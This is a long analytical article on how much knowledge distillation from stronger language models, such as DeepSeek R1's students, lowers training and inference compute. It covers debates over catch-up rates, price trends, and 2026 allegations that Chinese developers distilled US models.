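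Scher compared models' compute and scores directly, without an equation of this kind. He took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks compiled by the company Artificial Analysis. For each score level (5, 10, 15 and so on), he found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The compute needed fell 16-fold per year at the median level. The weighted average was a 57-fold fall per year, which he rounds to 60. This average gave no weight to the highest levels because few models had reached them.

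As a check, he compared two Alibaba models. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10²³ and scored higher. That is an 11-fold drop in training compute, or about 47-fold annualized. But the newer model reasons before answering, and it generated about seven times as many tokens in the tests.

| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute per year | Stated range |
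|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | halving in 4.5–14.3 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Most capable models, without distilled ones | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI, measured | Cheapest model at each level, 2023–2025 | 16× or 60× | – |
| MIRI, Scher's own expectation for the next year | Catch-up | 20× | 2–200× |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |

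The estimates rise as the measure moves from pre-training towards catch-up, as we would expect if distillation and other post-training methods contribute a lot. But the ranges overlap so much that the ordering is weak evidence that they do.

A more direct test is to compare estimates with and without distilled models. Ho, Denain and colleagues left them out to study how capability depends on the compute in a model's own final training run. With distilled models included, their estimated rate of algorithmic progress was about 5× a year, slightly lower than without them. They also tracked the models with the best training method at each date, where distilled models should matter most. With the value of k from the first Llama family, including distilled models raised that rate only from 8× to 9×.

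This could mean that distillation contributes little across a wide range of benchmarks. Or the two datasets may differ less than their labels suggest, since companies rarely disclose whether they used distillation. Ho, Denain and colleagues think that even OpenAI's o3, a frontier model when it appeared, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

### Objections to the 60-fold estimate

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind and co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, debated the estimate with Scher in comments on the post. He first argued that two models drove the result, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Both are widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with much less compute without any great advance. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the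 median stayed at 16×. Shah accepted that his claim was wrong, though he thought the average had changed a lot given how few models were removed.

Some of the individual lines are still implausible. The line for 45 points, for example, shows compute falling 30,000× a year. Grok 3 was the first model in the dataset to reach that level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with far less compute. Scher acknowledges that nobody invented a tenfold improvement in that week. The dataset also omits several companies, including OpenAI, that publish too little about their models' compute. Scher notes that OpenAI's o1 would have reached 45 points before Grok 3, plausibly with less compute, and made the line less steep.

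Shah took the spread of results, from about 1× to absurdly large numbers, as proof that the method is unreliable. Scher agreed that nobody should trust a particular figure, and gave a wide range for that reason, but said that even the lower results were mostly above the 3× he had previously believed. Ho, Denain and colleagues had tried nearly the same method and got a central estimate of 10×, with a range from 2× to 400×, but put it in an appendix because they didn't trust it. Scher thought they should have trusted it more than their preferred method, because that one depends on twelve Llama models.

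Shah also argued that the estimate is probably too high even as a measure of catch-up, because developers of later models are more likely to have tuned them to the benchmarks and because old test questions leak into newer training data. Scher accepted both as important limitations. As the earlier evidence on Qwen models and MATH suggests, these problems are probably worst for small models trained on competition problems, which also show the largest savings.

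They disagreed more about reasoning. Later models are more likely to reason at length, which raises their scores and the cost of running them but barely changes their training compute. Scher asked why this was any different from later models using a better network design. Shah replied that training compute used to be a good proxy for the total cost of a capability but no longer is. Scher thinks running costs are usually too small to matter for the dangerous uses he worries about, such as finding software exploits. Shah thinks they matter for the hardest tasks that are worth paying for.

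Another reader pointed out that some of the older models' index scores were estimates made by an unexplained method. Scher found similar rates using only models released since July 2024, with a median of about 17× and a weighted average of about 71×.

By the end, Scher's and Shah's forecasts were fairly close. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 after about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Scher predicted that a year later, the least training compute used by any model scoring 65 would be 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold fall. Shah predicted 3 × 10²³, a 13-fold fall. Shah expected true catch-up progress to be slower than his forecast implied, but he agreed that 3× was too low.

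### What R1's students saved

Estimates of this kind combine everything that developers improved over a period. To isolate one method, researchers calculate its compute-equivalent gain, meaning how many times more pre-training compute would have raised the score by the same amount. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Epoch AI did this for OpenAI's first reasoning models. It fitted an S-shaped curve linking the pre-training compute of earlier GPT models to their scores, found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute. The gain from reasoning was about 9x on GPQA Diamond and roughly 10x across several models and tests, with individual estimates from 1x to 100x.

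In April 2026 Epoch AI made a similar comparison for the models distilled from R1. It found that they needed several times less pre-training compute to reach their GPQA scores and several orders of magnitude less to reach their MATH scores, a difference it called suspicious.

Part of the difference may arise because a model near the top of a test needs much more compute to gain a few points, so any method that gains those points looks very efficient. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute multiplies a model's odds of answering correctly by e, or about 2.7. Raising a score from 50% to 57% then takes 1.9 times as much compute, while raising it from 90% to 97% takes 19 times as much. The students' MATH scores were much closer to the top than their GPQA scores. The Qwen models' memory of MATH questions would also raise the MATH estimate.

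Epoch AI looked at models that kept about 95% of their performance across many tests. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it contributed at most a 6× saving. Judging by their speed, OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models that taught them. People who compared answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini preferred GPT-5's only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do noticeably worse on some benchmarks. Epoch AI tentatively concluded that distillation gives several-fold savings when a developer wants broad ability, and much larger savings when it wants only a narrow skill.

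These examples mix savings in tokens, parameters and compute, so "several-fold" is a rough judgement. It is still a better guide than the figure for MATH, because a small model that matches a large one on a single test hasn't matched its capability under the definition of algorithmic progress.

### Who pays for the teacher?

Every estimate so far includes only the compute used to train the student. Epoch AI points out that researchers usually leave out the compute that went into the teacher, which makes the measured gain look larger.

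Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Suppose a student takes 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and fully matches R1, which none of R1's actual students do. The student's total compute is 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP if R1's training is not counted, 5 × 10²⁴ if all of it is counted, and 1.4 × 10²⁴ if it is split equally among ten students. The measured rate of progress is R1's compute divided by the student's total, adjusted to a full year.

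| How much of the teacher the student pays for | Student's compute (FLOP) | Yearly rate if the student comes a year later | Yearly rate if it comes six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 10²⁴ | 4× | 16× |
| One-tenth | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.9× | 8.2× |
| All | 5 × 10²⁴ | 0.8× | 0.6× |

The same pair of models can therefore count as rapid progress or a step backwards, depending on the accounting. If n students share the teacher's cost, the saving is 4n/(n + 4), so two students are enough for a net saving, at 1.3×, and the saving can never exceed 4×. Timing matters as much as accounting, because the saving from a student released after six months is squared when converted to a yearly rate.

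DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, is a real case with the same structure. It kept 97% of the ability of its teacher, Google's BERT, and its own training took 3% as much compute as BERT's. That is a more than thirtyfold saving if you don't count the compute used to train BERT. If you do, DistilBERT took 3% more compute than BERT and was slightly worse.

The training compute of R1's students can be approximated with a rule used by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which is that training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and its base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's figure. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion tokens. If it used the same number for the smaller models, the 14B student's base took about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the 32B student's took about 3.5 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning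 on R1's traces added less than a thousandth to each total.

The best Qwen student thus took nearly as much compute as R1 without matching it. Measured against R1, it shows almost no catch-up progress, even if its total excludes the compute used to train R1. The savings of several orders of magnitude that Epoch AI reports probably come from comparing the students with models that had no reasoning training, so they partly reflect what R1 had learned from RL.

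In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), mostly at Apple, ran controlled experiments to test whether distillation still saves compute when the teacher's training is counted. They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and the students learned to match the teachers' token probabilities during pre-training. If a teacher already existed or would serve many students, distillation gave a better student than ordinary training for the same compute, up to a limit that rose with the student's size. Given enough data and compute, ordinary training always caught up. If the developer had to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training used the compute better.

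These experiments measured how well the models predicted ordinary web text. Distillation may have a larger advantage for reasoning, since DeepSeek's 32B model trained with RL alone did far worse than the one trained on reasoning traces. But the advantage should still depend on the number of students, because the compute spent on the teacher is fixed and shared among them.

Even a developer who wants to count the teacher's compute may not know how far back to go. DeepSeek built R1 from the base model of DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI notes that V3 had itself learned partly from an earlier version of R1, which DeepSeek had built on a still older model. A full count would have to include every model in this chain and divide each one's compute among its students and its ordinary users. Nobody outside Sina Weibo can do this for VibeThinker, because its teachers are not publicly known.

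### The case for counting it

Scher thinks it is unprincipled to leave distilled models out of an estimate of catch-up progress. By default, existing models will help train future ones by writing data, supplying token probabilities or doing research. An estimate of when a small company or malicious group could build a model as good as today's best has no reason to exclude distillation, the method such a group would be most likely to use. The estimate also doesn't need to include the teacher's cost, because somebody else has already paid it.

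This seems right for that question, since the compute a newcomer needs has fallen, whatever the reason. But the answer holds only while the newcomer can get the teacher's outputs, as Scher acknowledges, citing reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. One reader of his post concluded that if models trained with little compute depend on distillation, somebody must first spend a great deal of compute on a larger model, so rapid catch-up is less worrying for governance than it would be if such models could be trained from scratch.

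### The case against counting it

The opposite view is that distilled gains should not count as algorithmic progress, because they depend on a stronger model. A better network design works without one, while distillation reduces the compute needed for a capability only after someone has used more compute to train a teacher that has it. On this view, the student needs little compute because it benefits from the teacher's training, so a measure of progress that ignores the teacher leaves out the compute spent on that training.

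The distinction matters most when people use a catch-up rate to forecast the frontier. The *Rosetta Stone* scale can roughly test whether the higher estimates could describe frontier progress. The best models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year from better methods and more compute combined. With k at 0.168, a 60-fold yearly gain in efficiency would add 0.168 × ln 60, or 0.69 units, which is more than the whole observed rise. A 20-fold gain would add 0.50, leaving almost nothing to attribute to growth in training compute, while a 6-fold gain would add 0.30.

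This check depends on k. With the lowest of the three values, 0.12, a 60-fold gain would add only 0.49 units. But developers were also increasing their compute rapidly, so a rate of 20× or more is much more plausible for catch-up than for the frontier. Forecasts of whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up their own improvement depend on the frontier rate. Using a catch-up rate instead would make runaway acceleration look more likely than the evidence supports, unless distillation also improves the largest models.

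### Progress in data

Epoch AI's article suggests calling most of what these estimates measure "software progress", which covers both algorithms and data, rather than "algorithmic progress". GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a rate of 10× a year implies that V3 is about a million times more efficient, but their designs don't look different enough to explain that. The article follows the researcher Beren Millidge in attributing most of the improvement to better training data, including text written by stronger models.

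Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues warned that their method can't separate better data from better algorithms. If a newer model needs fewer tokens to reach the same error, its tokens may be better or its algorithm may use them better.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) classes distillation as a data improvement. The author guesses that changes to the core learning algorithm since the Transformer, the network design that nearly all language models use, have saved less than tenfold in total since 2018. As a check, the author considers nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 at about a six-hundredth of the cost, and guesses that 6× of the saving came from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from engineering and 8× from better data. These factors multiply to 600, but other combinations would too, and the author describes the post as quick work by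 a non-expert.

Data may not explain everything, because Epoch AI acknowledges that some of the studies that found rapid progress tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data. Its second explanation is that some improvements save more compute as training runs grow. In experiments it cites, a Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Developers who adopted the Transformer and kept scaling up would seem to make steady algorithmic progress without inventing anything more.

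The data explanation fits small reasoning models unusually well. Stanford's Alpaca and DeepSeek's students were trained by the same basic procedure and differed mainly in their base models and training text. The algorithmic advance was the RL that taught R1 to write long worked solutions. Kim and colleagues' experiment with SFT on an RL-trained model's solutions suggests that a student can gain the benefit of such an advance through its training data. Counting the gain once for R1 and again for each student would make sense when measuring how widely the ability has spread, but it would overstate how often anyone had found a better way to train a model.

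## How much cheaper does distillation make a capability in use?

A developer pays once to train a model, but users pay for every question they ask it. A distilled student can therefore save users a lot of money even when distillation saves little training compute.

### The cost of a correct answer

For each token it writes, a language model does about two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, with each parameter it uses. The compute for an answer is therefore roughly

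2 × parameters used per token × tokens per attempt × number of attempts

The computer must also hold the whole model in memory. For R1, that means all 671 billion parameters, although its design, known as a mixture of experts, uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The table assumes one byte of memory per parameter.

| Model | Billion FLOP per token | Memory (GB) | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
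| R1 | 74 | 671 | 79.8 |
| 32B student | 64 | 32 | 72.6 |
| 14B student | 28 | 14 | 69.7 |
| 7B student | 14 | 7 | 55.5 |
| 1.5B student | 3 | 1.5 | 28.9 |

The 32B student needs about a twentieth of R1's memory but does 86% as much arithmetic per token as R1. The 1.5B student does about a twenty-fifth as much as R1, but it solves far fewer problems. Compute per correct answer, which is the compute per attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed, is a fairer measure.

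Jiang and colleagues measured the average length of AIME attempts for the 1.5B student and several models made from it by RL. For R1 and the 32B student, the table uses two assumed lengths. One is 12,270 tokens, the average measured for the 1.5B student. The other is 6,100 tokens, the average for mathematics in DeepSeek's fine-tuning data, which is probably too low for AIME because DeepSeek kept only correct attempts.

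| Model | Tokens per attempt | AIME 2024 | Trillion FLOP per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 12,270 (assumed) | 79.8 | 1,138 |
| R1 | 6,100 (assumed) | 79.8 | 566 |
| 32B student | 12,270 (assumed) | 72.6 | 1,082 |
| 1.5B student | 12,270 | 28.1 | 131 |
| 1.5B student + DeepScaleR | 8,888 | 38.5 | 69 |
| 1.5B student + JustRL | 9,183 | 53.5 | 51 |
| 1.5B student + R³ | 7,574 | 47.5 | 48 |

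If the 32B student writes as much as R1, it uses only 5% less compute per correct answer. The 1.5B student uses four to nine times less than R1, not 25 times less. In the best case, RL then cut the 1.5B student's compute per correct answer by a further factor of 2.7, partly by shortening its attempts. Jiang and colleagues' method encouraged shorter attempts directly by giving shorter correct answers a larger reward.

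These figures are useful only to someone who can recognise a correct answer. They are also averages, and success rates vary widely between problems. Suppose a model solves one problem in 55% of attempts and another in 1%. Its average is 28%, or one correct answer for every 3.6 attempts. Someone who needs both problems solved should expect to make about two attempts at the first and 100 at the second. The 1.5B student failed all 16 of its attempts on nine of the 30 AIME problems, so repeating cheap attempts is a poor substitute for using R1 on those problems.

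Someone who can't check answers could make many attempts and take the most common answer. The 7B student scored 83.3 this way with 64 attempts, while R1 scored 79.8 with one. But if the attempts are equally long, 64 by a 7B model take 12 times as much compute as one by R1.

VibeThinker-1.5B is the strongest case for a large saving. It matched R1 on AIME 2024 in single attempts, so it is cheaper to use than R1 unless its attempts are at least 25 times as long.

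What users pay also depends on more than compute. A graphics processor spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory, and one fetch can serve many requests if they are processed together as a batch. *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026) reports that the cost of an output token varies by a factor of 10 to 48 depending on how full the batch is. A student serving one person on an otherwise idle machine could therefore cost more per token than R1 serving many users. A busy provider gains little from replacing R1 with the 32B student, but someone without 671 GB of suitable memory can run the student and not R1.

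### Long traces or a larger model?

Reasoning traces make answers longer, so a developer could instead spend the same budget on running a larger model that answers briefly. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) compared the two options in *Scale or Reason?*, first released as *When Does Reasoning Matter?*. Their teacher, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, answered every training question twice, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off. The answers with traces were 5 to 20 times as long. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes on each set of answers and tested them on 18 benchmarks.

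The table shows the results after training on 1.3 million general questions. The maths tests require the student to write its own answer, while the general-knowledge tests are multiple-choice.

| Student | Maths, direct answers | Maths, traces | General, direct answers | General, traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 17.7 | 22.4 | 49.6 | 43.5 |
| 1.5B | 24.1 | 43.7 | 65.2 | 65.0 |
| 3B | 39.9 | 55.4 | 72.0 | 75.6 |
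| 7B | 45.0 | 66.3 | 79.1 | 84.2 |
| 14B | 53.6 | 74.7 | 82.3 | 90.4 |

Training on reasoning traces usually beat training on direct answers at equal model size, but usually lost at equal compute. On the general multiple-choice questions, the 7B student trained on direct answers did slightly better than the 3B student trained on traces, with a fifth of the training compute. In maths, the 7B direct-answer student roughly matched the 1.5B student trained on traces and took 1.6 times less compute to train. It probably took less compute to run as well. If the 1.5B model writes seven times as many tokens, it uses 1.5 × 7 = 10.5 units of compute for every 7 that the 7B model uses.

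Boizard and colleagues conclude that direct answers gave the best trade-off, or close to it, in most settings. Traces did as well or better only on open-ended tasks and in students of at least 7 billion parameters. Their description of the training results for those larger students is inconsistent. They say in one place that no student trained on traces matched a direct-answer student of equal training compute, and in another that traces were on the frontier from 7 billion parameters up.

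These results are weaker evidence against traces than they first appear. None of the direct-answer students came close to the 74.7 in maths that the 14B student reached with traces. A direct-answer student using the same compute as that student would have to be several times larger than 14B. The researchers didn't train one, so their comparison at that level of compute relies on extending a fitted curve. Their training compute also covers only fine-tuning, and a larger base model takes much more compute to pre-train. The direct answers came from the same teacher as the traces, so the experiment compares two kinds of distillation and can't show what distillation adds.

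It does show how a developer could get much of the benefit more cheaply. Training first on direct answers and then on traces, with traces making up only a quarter of the examples, produced most of the gain. When the researchers shuffled the two kinds together and kept traces below half, the student models improved at maths while still writing short answers.

Small students waste the most compute on traces because they are wrong more often, and wrong attempts were 1.5 to 2 times as long as correct ones across all sizes. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025), distilling QwQ-32B-Preview into chat models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters made their answers much longer and lowered their scores on MATH and AIME 2024. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), which analysed 151 runs on seven benchmarks, found that extra reasoning tokens helped more on problems that need a sequence of inferences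 than on recall questions or tests where models already scored near the maximum.

### How fast is the price of a fixed score falling?

Prices reflect distillation and everything else that makes models cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) multiplied the number of tokens models used on a benchmark by the lowest prices offered between April 2024 and November 2025. It then estimated how quickly the price of reaching a given score fell among the models with the best trade-offs between price and score.

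| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× | 2.4–11.5× |
| Mock AIME | 11.7× | 5.3–25.9× |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× | 0.7–32× |

The cost-capability frontier was moving quickly, but the cost of running the best model of the day rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year over the same benchmarks, because developers were building larger models that reasoned for longer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* points out that harder tasks often need more steps. A distilled student makes each step cheaper but still has to take all of them.

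Other estimates vary much more widely. Epoch AI had earlier found that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. It measured the price per token, which overstates the saving when a newer model needs more tokens for the same question. The statistical method can matter as much. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks* fitted a trend to one set of coding results in three ways and found that the cost halved every 2.43, 1.41 or 1.03 months, which is a 31-fold to 3,000-fold fall in a year.

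Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. Zhu combined benchmark scores into one scale of capability and estimated how list prices per token changed at constant capability. Prices fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, but didn't fall in the last seven months of that period. When Zhu removed six benchmarks that showed signs of contamination, the ranking of models barely changed, but the estimated fall shrank to about 30% a year.

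One reason for the gap is that Zhu's index covers models across the whole market, while Gundlach and colleagues tracked the best deals. But even the cheapest models above Zhu's capability thresholds became only 37% to 57% cheaper each year. The remaining difference may depend on how demanding the threshold is, because the most recent capabilities get cheaper fastest and older ones are already cheap. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest GPQA scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest, and prices also fell faster at Zhu's higher threshold.

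Neither estimate shows how the price of a completed task has changed. Zhu couldn't tell whether it had risen or fallen, because the token counts covered only the summer of 2026. Zhu also cites an estimate by Emberson and Roodman that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, but had data on only 14 of the 87 models used in that estimate.

### Running a model on one graphics card

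In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. High-end consumer cards have 24 or 32 GB of memory. Rounding each parameter to half a byte usually lowers accuracy slightly, but it shrinks the 32B student to about 16 GB, which leaves room on the card for its working memory. At the same precision, R1 would take 336 GB, more than ten of the largest cards can hold.

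The delay was shorter for competition mathematics. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that o1 scored 74.4 on AIME 2024, and four months later the 32B student scored 72.6, less than one problem behind. The student still trailed the weaker o1-preview in science. Epoch AI's estimate may therefore be too long for mathematics and too short for subjects that depend on stored knowledge.

Distillation probably did more to bring this capability to consumer cards than to lower prices. Competition between providers can lower prices but can't shrink a model, and the memory of consumer cards grows slowly. Developers had to put R1's mathematical skill into a much smaller model, and RL alone had produced a far weaker one at 32B.

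### How much of the fall is due to distillation?

Gundlach and colleagues split the fall in prices into competition, cheaper hardware and algorithmic progress, three factors that multiply to give the total. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so providers have little room to charge more than their costs. The researchers therefore attributed the difference between the price trends for all models and for open ones to competition. They then divided out the fall in hardware costs, about 30% a year, and credited the rest to algorithmic progress.

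| Cause | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Algorithmic progress | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| Total yearly fall | 5.3× | 11.7× |

Their definition of algorithmic progress includes distillation along with better training data and mixture-of-experts designs, so on these figures distillation accounts for some part of a threefold yearly fall. The other contributions can be large. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, and if it used all its parameters for every token, it would do 18 times as much arithmetic and the 32B student would look like an enormous saving. Open mixture-of-experts models were also many of the best deals at middling and high prices, though they tended to be newer and have other improvements.

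Distillation's share could exceed the threefold figure, however. If closed developers used distillation more effectively than open ones, the method would attribute the extra savings to competition. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch AI believes were distilled from larger ones, could have had this effect.

Zhu's data weakly suggest that they did. Three months, February, May and September 2025, account for 63% of the total fall in the index. The new models in May included GPT-4.1 mini and nano, and those in September included GPT-5 mini and nano. When Zhu left out each month's new models, 86% of the May fall and all of the September fall disappeared, so prices fell in those months mainly because cheaper models arrived, not because sellers discounted old ones. But 20 new models arrived in September, and Zhu didn't separate the distilled ones from the rest. February's new models included R1,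 whose low price came at least as much from its design and its developer's pricing as from distillation.

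## Can a developer that distils from a stronger rival catch up or overtake it?

DeepSeek's small models learned from a teacher model that DeepSeek owned. A company can also train on the answers of a competitor's model if it can send that model questions. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the large US developers' joint body, distinguishes authorised distillation from "adversarial" distillation, which the model's owner has not permitted. The training works the same way in both cases. The effect on the frontier depends on how far copied outputs can take a company that has much less compute than the owner.

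### A tenfold gap in compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI considers whether greater efficiency could make up for a gap of that size. An improvement that halves everyone's compute needs leaves a tenfold gap unchanged, so only methods that help the poorer company more can narrow it.

Epoch AI thinks a follower can overtake the leader only by inventing better methods. A shortage of compute encourages invention, and DeepSeek has devised several efficient techniques. But testing ideas takes compute, and AI companies spend most of theirs on experiments. Richer companies also pay researchers more. Epoch AI puts junior researchers' pay at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google developed the Transformer and OpenAI developed the first reasoning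 models, and both companies are rich in compute.

Copying a leader's methods is easier. A small academic team took seven months to come fairly close to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, scoring 80.3 against its 90.2 on one measure of accuracy. But leaders can copy followers too, and they keep improving while a follower spends perhaps three months training a model with a new method.

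Distillation helps followers more than the leader, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI guesses that it lets a follower get very close to the leader's broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less.

The capability scale built by Ho, Denain and colleagues lets us roughly convert the follower's lag into months. With their estimate of k, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods would be 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units, behind. The best models gain about 0.55 units a year, so the follower would trail by about eight months. If distillation had the same effect as four times as much compute, the compute gap would shrink to 2.5-fold and the lag to 0.15 units, or about three months. These figures are as uncertain as k, and they leave out the time the follower spends collecting data and training.

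To overtake the leader in this example, the follower would need a new method that the leader didn't have and that helped more than having 2.5 times as much compute. Without distillation, the method would have to help more than having ten times as much compute. So distillation can make overtaking easier, but the follower can't overtake by distillation alone.

### What a rival's outputs contribute

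There is a good case that followers depend on their rivals' models even less than this suggests. Developers mostly use distilled data to prepare a model for RL on its own attempts. But they can get the early successes that RL needs in other ways, such as sampling many attempts and fine-tuning on the correct ones. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without any example traces. The harder work is building varied practice tasks and checkers that the model can't exploit, which a rival's solutions don't provide.

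US developers also buy worked solutions, from human experts. Querying a strong model is a cheaper way to get similar data, and China has plenty of experts who could write it. Interconnected's *why do some chinese ai labs distill* predicts that Chinese suppliers would meet the demand if access to US models ended. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, instead treats China's small industry for expert data as a sign that its developers depend on US models. The industry's small size fits either view, because a company that can query Claude cheaply has little reason to hire experts, even if it could.

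Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, takes a middle position. Epoch AI cites his view that developing reasoning across many kinds of task typically requires large-scale RL, but also his judgement that the 100 billion tokens MiniMax may have collected from Claude could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he describes today's distillation as a form of synthetic data. In Interconnects' *RL backlog*, he says it is extremely unlikely that DeepSeek trained on o1's reasoning traces, partly because users couldn't see them.

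Distilled data and RL are harder to separate when a task has no simple checker. CNAS gives the example of converting a large codebase to another programming language, where only a very capable model can judge whether the result works. A follower can use a rival's model to grade its own model's attempts, in which case its RL also depends on the rival's model.

Some models depend heavily on a good starting point. DeepSeek's 32B model, for example, did far better after SFT on traces than after RL alone. A company with large models, good checkers and plenty of compute for RL could probably recover from losing access to its rivals' models. A smaller company would find it harder. Interconnected also expects a cut-off to hurt independent Chinese developers more than the big technology companies.

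### The allegations against Chinese developers

US officials believe that distillation matters much more than this. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). They called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development and said the companies had used proxy services to get around regional restrictions.

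The advisory is more specific than earlier accusations, but some of its details only weakly support its claim about DeepSeek. The agencies list twelve US models that they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in January 2025, but Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, all on the list, came out later that year. DeepSeek could have used those three for later versions of R1 and V3, but it couldn't have used most of the listed models to build the original R1.

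The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic published Fable 5's system card in June 2026, and Moonshot was already answering questions about K3 in July. If the agencies are right, Moonshot probably added the data late in K3's training, after it had built the base model.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had itself accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. Lambert estimates that these exchanges amount to 150 billion to 400 billion tokens.

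CNAS argues that a third of this total would exceed R1's fine-tuning data, which it puts at 6.4 billion tokens, by "orders of magnitude". A third is 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times as much, which is closer to one order of magnitude. The exchanges also weren't split equally, since MiniMax allegedly accounted for at least 10 million of them. Even so, the data would be enough for very extensive fine-tuning.

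In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September, OpenAI reported a smaller campaign in July to obtain its models' hidden reasoning, and said people associated with Moonshot were at its core. The campaign peaked at 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users in two days, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI didn't say how many of these attempts succeeded or whether one group was behind them all. If every request had produced 10,000 tokens, the total would be 160 million, about 4% of the data that DeepSeek used for R1's students. But s1 improved greatly with only 1,000 traces, so even a small number could help a follower with a particular skill.

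CNAS also points out that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, and thinks firms in such a competitive market wouldn't go to this trouble if it didn't benefit them. That seems right, but it shows only that the outputs are worth more than they cost. A company would pay for a shortcut that saved it two months, even if it could manage without one.

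### The replies and the Chinese documents

According to The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry called the US accusations baseless. It described distillation as a neutral technique used worldwide, and accused Washington of a double standard because US companies distil Chinese models too. Moonshot had denied in July that it made Kimi K3 by distillation.

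The ministry is right that copying goes both ways. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, a US company, began fine-tuning its model Inkling with synthetic data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But Moonshot had released K2.5 openly, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. According to bayesiansapien's *The Distillation Panic* (2026), Lambert objects that the phrase "distillation attacks" confuses an ordinary technique with breaking a provider's rules to get the data.

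Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job adverts and company and government documents, and published its findings in November 2026. The account in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* includes these examples:

- Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples.
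- Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.
- Researchers at the same university and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents, and trained a smaller model on them.

The documents show that distillation from US models is common in China and that researchers describe it openly. Beijing also encourages distillation in general, as a way to spread cheap AI through manufacturing. But the projects described in the documents fine-tuned existing models for particular purposes, so they provide little evidence of how much China's strongest models have benefited from distilling American ones.

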